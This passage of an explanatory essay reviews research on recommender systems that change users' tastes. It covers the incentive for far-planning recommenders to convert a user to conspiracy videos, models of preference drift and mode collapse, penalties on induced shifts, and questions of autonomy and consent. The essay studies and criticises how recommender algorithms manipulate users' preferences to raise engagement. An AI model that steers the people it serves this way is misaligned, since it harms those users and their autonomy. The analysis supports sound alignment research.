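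Those totals score each video by the person's taste at the time. A designer could instead use the person's taste at the start, their taste at the end, or the taste they would have had without the system. The table assumes that the person would never have come to like conspiracy videos without the system.

| Taste used to score the videos | Twenty comedies | Twenty conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
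| At the start | 140 | 60 |
| At the time of each video | 140 | 159 |
| At the end | 140 | 180 |
| Without the system | 140 | 60 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight objectives, including these four. Recommenders that plan ahead usually add up clicks or ratings as they arrive, so they score each item by the user's taste at the time. The hidden-state algorithms of Choi and colleagues and of Hwang and colleagues do the same. In the 2024 paper's main example, Bob loses 100 points from his first conspiracy recommendation and gains 100 from each later one. An algorithm that plans at least three rounds ahead therefore scores higher by converting him. If Bob's final taste determines the score, one round is enough, because the converted Bob approves of the recommendation that converted him.

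Using the starting taste can trap people, even though it seems safer. If Bob likes conspiracy videos when the system first learns his taste, the system will keep showing them, and it will steer him back to them if he loses interest. Using the starting taste can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

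Aiming for the taste a person would have had without the system at least allows that taste to mature. If friends would have introduced someone to opera next year anyway, the system can recommend opera from then on. But this target doesn't reward the system for helping people develop their tastes further than they would have without it, and the designer has to guess what those tastes would have been.

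Changing how far the algorithm plans ahead is not a reliable fix either. In the comedy example, an algorithm that looks ten videos ahead stays with comedy, while one that looks eleven ahead switches. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of taste, an algorithm that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average rating can be higher afterward than it ever could be before. But an algorithm that doesn't look ahead has no incentive to avoid clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and ignores the later loss of the user's trust.

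The most cautious of the eight objectives accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as having no system, according to every taste the person could come to have. Replacing a badly dubbed comedy with a well-dubbed one might pass this test. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings. They assume that the designer knows everyone's tastes and how those tastes change, so more data would not resolve the disagreement between objectives.

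### Taste that turns towards what it likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out what happens under one specific rule of change. A taste vector p and an item q both have length 1, so only their directions matter, and the rating is p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each item,

next p = p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1.

The step size η sets how impressionable the person is. Their taste turns towards an item they like and away from one they dislike. The rule comes from research on opinions, where it describes people who become more convinced of their views when they get messages they already agree with.

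Suppose taste starts at (1, 0), η is 0.1, and the algorithm keeps showing an item at +45°, which is (0.71, 0.71). The first rating is 0.71. The first showing moves taste to (1.05, 0.05) before rescaling, a turn of about 3°. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between taste and item by 1.1. After ten showings, taste has turned 24° and the rating has risen to 0.93. After thirty showings, the rating is above 0.99.

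High ratings are therefore very easy to get, because the algorithm can repeat any item the person likes even slightly until they rate it highly. In this example, it loses less than 6 rating points in total compared with a perfect match, however long the session lasts. The algorithm only has to learn whether the person likes or dislikes an item.

Personalised recommendations can then narrow people's tastes. If two people's tastes lie at 10° and 40°, and the closest item to both is at 25°, recommending each person's best match eventually moves both tastes to 25°. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. People lose whatever made their taste different from the nearest item in the catalogue, even if the population doesn't split into opposing camps.

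Counts of what a whole population watches can't show whether individual tastes have narrowed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations shifted plays from a few big hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. Each viewer's taste could still have narrowed if different viewers narrowed towards different titles.

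### Holding taste steady with random choices

Dean and Morgenstern then give the algorithm a different goal, to keep taste close to where it started. Repeating the single closest item fails because taste moves to that item, so they have the algorithm choose at random among items whose pulls on taste cancel out.

Suppose a user's taste is (1, 0), and one item lies at +45° and another at −45°. With η = 0.1, showing the first item moves the taste to (1.05, 0.05), and showing the second moves it to (1.05, −0.05). If the algorithm shows each half the time, the average is (1.05, 0), which still points in the original direction.

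The average doesn't show what happens to individuals. These two items are at right angles, so a person's taste depends only on how many more times one item has come up than the other. After a hundred random choices, one item typically leads by ten, which turns taste about 24° towards it. After many thousands, most people's tastes lie close to one item or the other. Strictly alternating the two items would keep taste within 3° of its starting point forever.

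Random choice works only if something pulls taste back when it drifts. The average of the matrix q qᵀ over the random choices measures the pull in each direction. For items at ±45° to the original taste, the pull is ½ both along that taste and across it, so neither pull is stronger. For items at ±30°, the pull is ¾ along and ¼ across, and drift across the original taste shrinks by nearly 5% a round on average.

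Dean and Morgenstern's convergence theorem holds only if there is such a difference in pull. It also assumes that η falls over time, as if people became less impressionable. The guarantee is weak in practice. One of its constants could be anything below 175, and even if that constant is only 1, the 90% confidence bound for the ±30° items is uninformative for more than the first 100,000 recommendations.

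For a larger catalogue, standard optimisation software can find suitable probabilities if the items lie close enough to the person's taste on all sides. The method also requires the person's starting taste as an input. Dean and Morgenstern show when ratings contain enough information to recover it, but leave an algorithm for noisy ratings to later work.

Keeping taste steady also reduces enjoyment somewhat. Enjoyment is about 0.87 per item with the ±30° mix, but it would soon be nearly 1 if either item were repeated. These results depend on the assumed rule, which leaves out boredom and which the paper doesn't test on people.

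### Penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, allow tastes to change but penalize the algorithm for changing them. To do this, they estimate how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it. They train a neural network on past menus and choices to predict each person's next choice. The network first estimates the person's current taste, then converts that estimate into a predicted choice using a formula fixed in advance. They then run the network forward with the new recommender to forecast how tastes would change.

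They then compare the forecast with two baselines: the person's starting taste, and the taste the person would develop if the system recommended at random, which they call the natural shift. The penalty is the value of the recommended items under the person's actual taste minus their value under the baseline taste.

With r as the value under the actual taste, r₀ under the starting taste and rₙ under the natural one, charging a third of each penalty gives

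r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ).

The penalty therefore gives equal weight to three versions of the person. The researchers tested it on simulated people whose tastes shift towards whatever they expect the feed to serve well. People with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The table compares myopic algorithms, which maximise only the next reward, with planners, which also take later rewards into account.

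| Value of the recommendations by | Myopic | Planner | Myopic with penalty | Planner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary planner got the most engagement by moving people's tastes into one region. Its recommendations had no value by the standards those people started with. The penalty reversed this but reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, more than the "slight expense" the paper describes.

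The penalised planner's high sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that sum. A penalised planner trained only on the neural network's forecasts still scored 15.52 with the true simulated people, which is a more useful result. But the network predicted a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised planner trained the same way, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. The network ranked the two planners correctly, but a designer who relied on its figures would have underestimated the unpenalised planner's harm.

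The researchers designed this world to give a planner something to exploit, and they say real platforms may differ. The natural baseline is also less neutral than it sounds. If 60% of a catalogue is celebrity gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip. Under the mere-exposure equation of Curmei and colleagues, random recommendations leave people with weak feelings about everything, and people are unlikely to have ended up that way on their own.

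Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the 2024 analysis but consider its most cautious objective too close to a recommendation to do nothing. They think influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Their system would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on its influence. One limit is on how much conflict it may create between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values, and another is on how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end.

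The second limit would not protect Bob, because he has no regrets after his conversion. He would need a further limit on how far the system may shift his preferences, which Kanwal and Tran also want. They offer a mathematical sketch without experiments, and someone would still have to choose the numbers.

### The case for cultivating taste

Many people are glad of tastes they had to acquire. If the conspiracy videos in the first example were operas and every number stayed the same, the person would finish the twenty operas with a pleasure they didn't have before, and it would seem reasonable to judge by their final taste. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story about Bob, with identical mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable. A formula that uses only the ratings can't distinguish the two cases.

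Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises an economic model of slowly built appreciation from *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (Journal of Cultural Economics, 2026). In the model, enjoyment of a style follows an inverted U as familiarity grows. A human or algorithmic curator chooses what to show to maximise engagement, and can go wrong in two ways.

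A curator may account for the effect of familiarity but plan over too short a period. In the opera example, a trial of ten operas ends one point behind ten comedies, so the curator drops opera just before it would have come out ahead. Knight notes that platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while people can take years to appreciate a genre. Hip-hop took two decades to become the top-selling music in America, and he argues that an algorithm testing it on disco fans in 1978 would have dropped it.

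A curator may also mistake familiarity for quality. It then overplays a good item until people tire of it, and never learns that a rest would restore their enjoyment. Its predictions can be very accurate, because its own recommendations keep producing the boredom it predicts. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in the model, such a curator eventually stops exploring.

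Moderate errors in the curator's predictions therefore make listeners better off in the long run. Listeners get a break from their favourites and hear unfamiliar styles, though too many errors waste their time. Dolan reports that the effect held on average over a thousand simulation runs and was stronger with three or more items to choose from. But the errors help because the curator is mistaken or short-sighted to begin with. Deliberate exploration and longer tests, which Knight also recommends, address that cause more directly.

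The theorem about planning horizons is a problem for his advice to look further ahead, because a platform that plans far enough ahead to teach people to enjoy opera also plans far enough ahead to convert Bob. The advice also depends on how tastes change. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing opera to someone who dislikes it makes them dislike it more, so Knight's accidental recommendations would do harm.

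The model uses no data from listeners. The closest evidence is a slight early rise in how much people listen to new songs on Deezer, measured for single songs over two months. Liking for a whole genre could grow much more over several years, but nobody has measured that in a comparable way.

Other economic work also treats taste as something people build. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Lokwani Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) models musical taste as learning that continues with every encounter, to explain why some national music markets stay diverse and others become formulaic. In an earlier model, *Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste*, people can settle into more than one stable pattern, which may explain why a population divides into fans and everyone else. If so, a person may have no single natural taste for a penalty to protect, because a small early push could have determined whether they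 became a fan.

Someone also has to decide which tastes are worth cultivating. *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content* notes that studies of how recommenders favour some genres give no guidance on what curation would be appropriate.

An algorithm can avoid choosing people's tastes for them by following their curiosity. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) proposes a measure of curiosity that matched what people reported in a survey. When a major video-streaming platform added the measure to its recommender in a large randomised test, engagement rose significantly. Curiosity is therefore a practical objective, but higher engagement doesn't show that anyone's tastes broadened or that they were glad of the change.

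### Autonomy and consent

A taste for conspiracy videos and a taste for opera may differ in whether the person wants to have them. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. On this view, a recommender supports someone's autonomy if it helps them acquire a taste for opera that they wish they had. It undermines their autonomy if it draws them into watching conspiracy videos when they wish they didn't, even if their ratings are higher.

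Behaviour is a poor guide to these second-order desires. Brown imagines stopping at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, hate this one, or have looked up because his spouse was talking. Many people also evidently want to watch less than they do. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them to the final weeks, without being paid to.

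People can also learn about themselves from recommendations. Brown cites a journalist who realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify recommended to her. But in another of his examples, a progressive Muslim woman is shown content for conservative Muslims because of the neighbourhood she lives in, and wrongly infers that she behaves like one. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

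Anthony Cross, in the Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism, worries that people who rely too heavily on recommendations explore less and get less satisfaction from art. Systems built to captivate them favour art that is attractive and easy at first, which reshapes their tastes in ways that tie them to the platform. This is a reason to help people towards more demanding art, but only if they want the help, because otherwise the platform replaces one unrequested influence with another.

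Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys showing that some users already protect themselves by choosing what to watch partly based on how it will affect later recommendations. This leaves users to guard against changes in their own tastes, and they may not notice a gradual change.

An algorithm can't simply rely on people's consent to changes in their tastes, because that consent can change along with the tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders it to get her fast food. Respecting either request means overriding the other. People who consent beforehand also don't yet know what having the new taste is like, and by the time they can approve of it afterwards, the system has already changed them.

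A platform could ask listeners both before and after it tries to change their tastes. A listener might agree to an hour of opera a week for two months. The platform would then return to an ordinary feed for several weeks before asking whether they want more. A lasting change in taste could still influence the second answer, but the listener would have agreed to the attempt before it began.

Keeping taste fixed is also an intervention. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the random mix at ±30° pulls taste back whatever made it move. Suppose a friend's record collection turns someone's taste by 20°. With η at 0.1, fifty recommendations from the old mix would on average bring it back to about 2° from where it started. The algorithm would have undone a change that the person made for themselves. Carroll and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences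 static.

Users could choose the algorithm's aim through a setting with three options: keep to what I like now, follow me as I change, or help me like something new. Each option needs a different objective. The platform would still have to choose a default for people who never open the settings.
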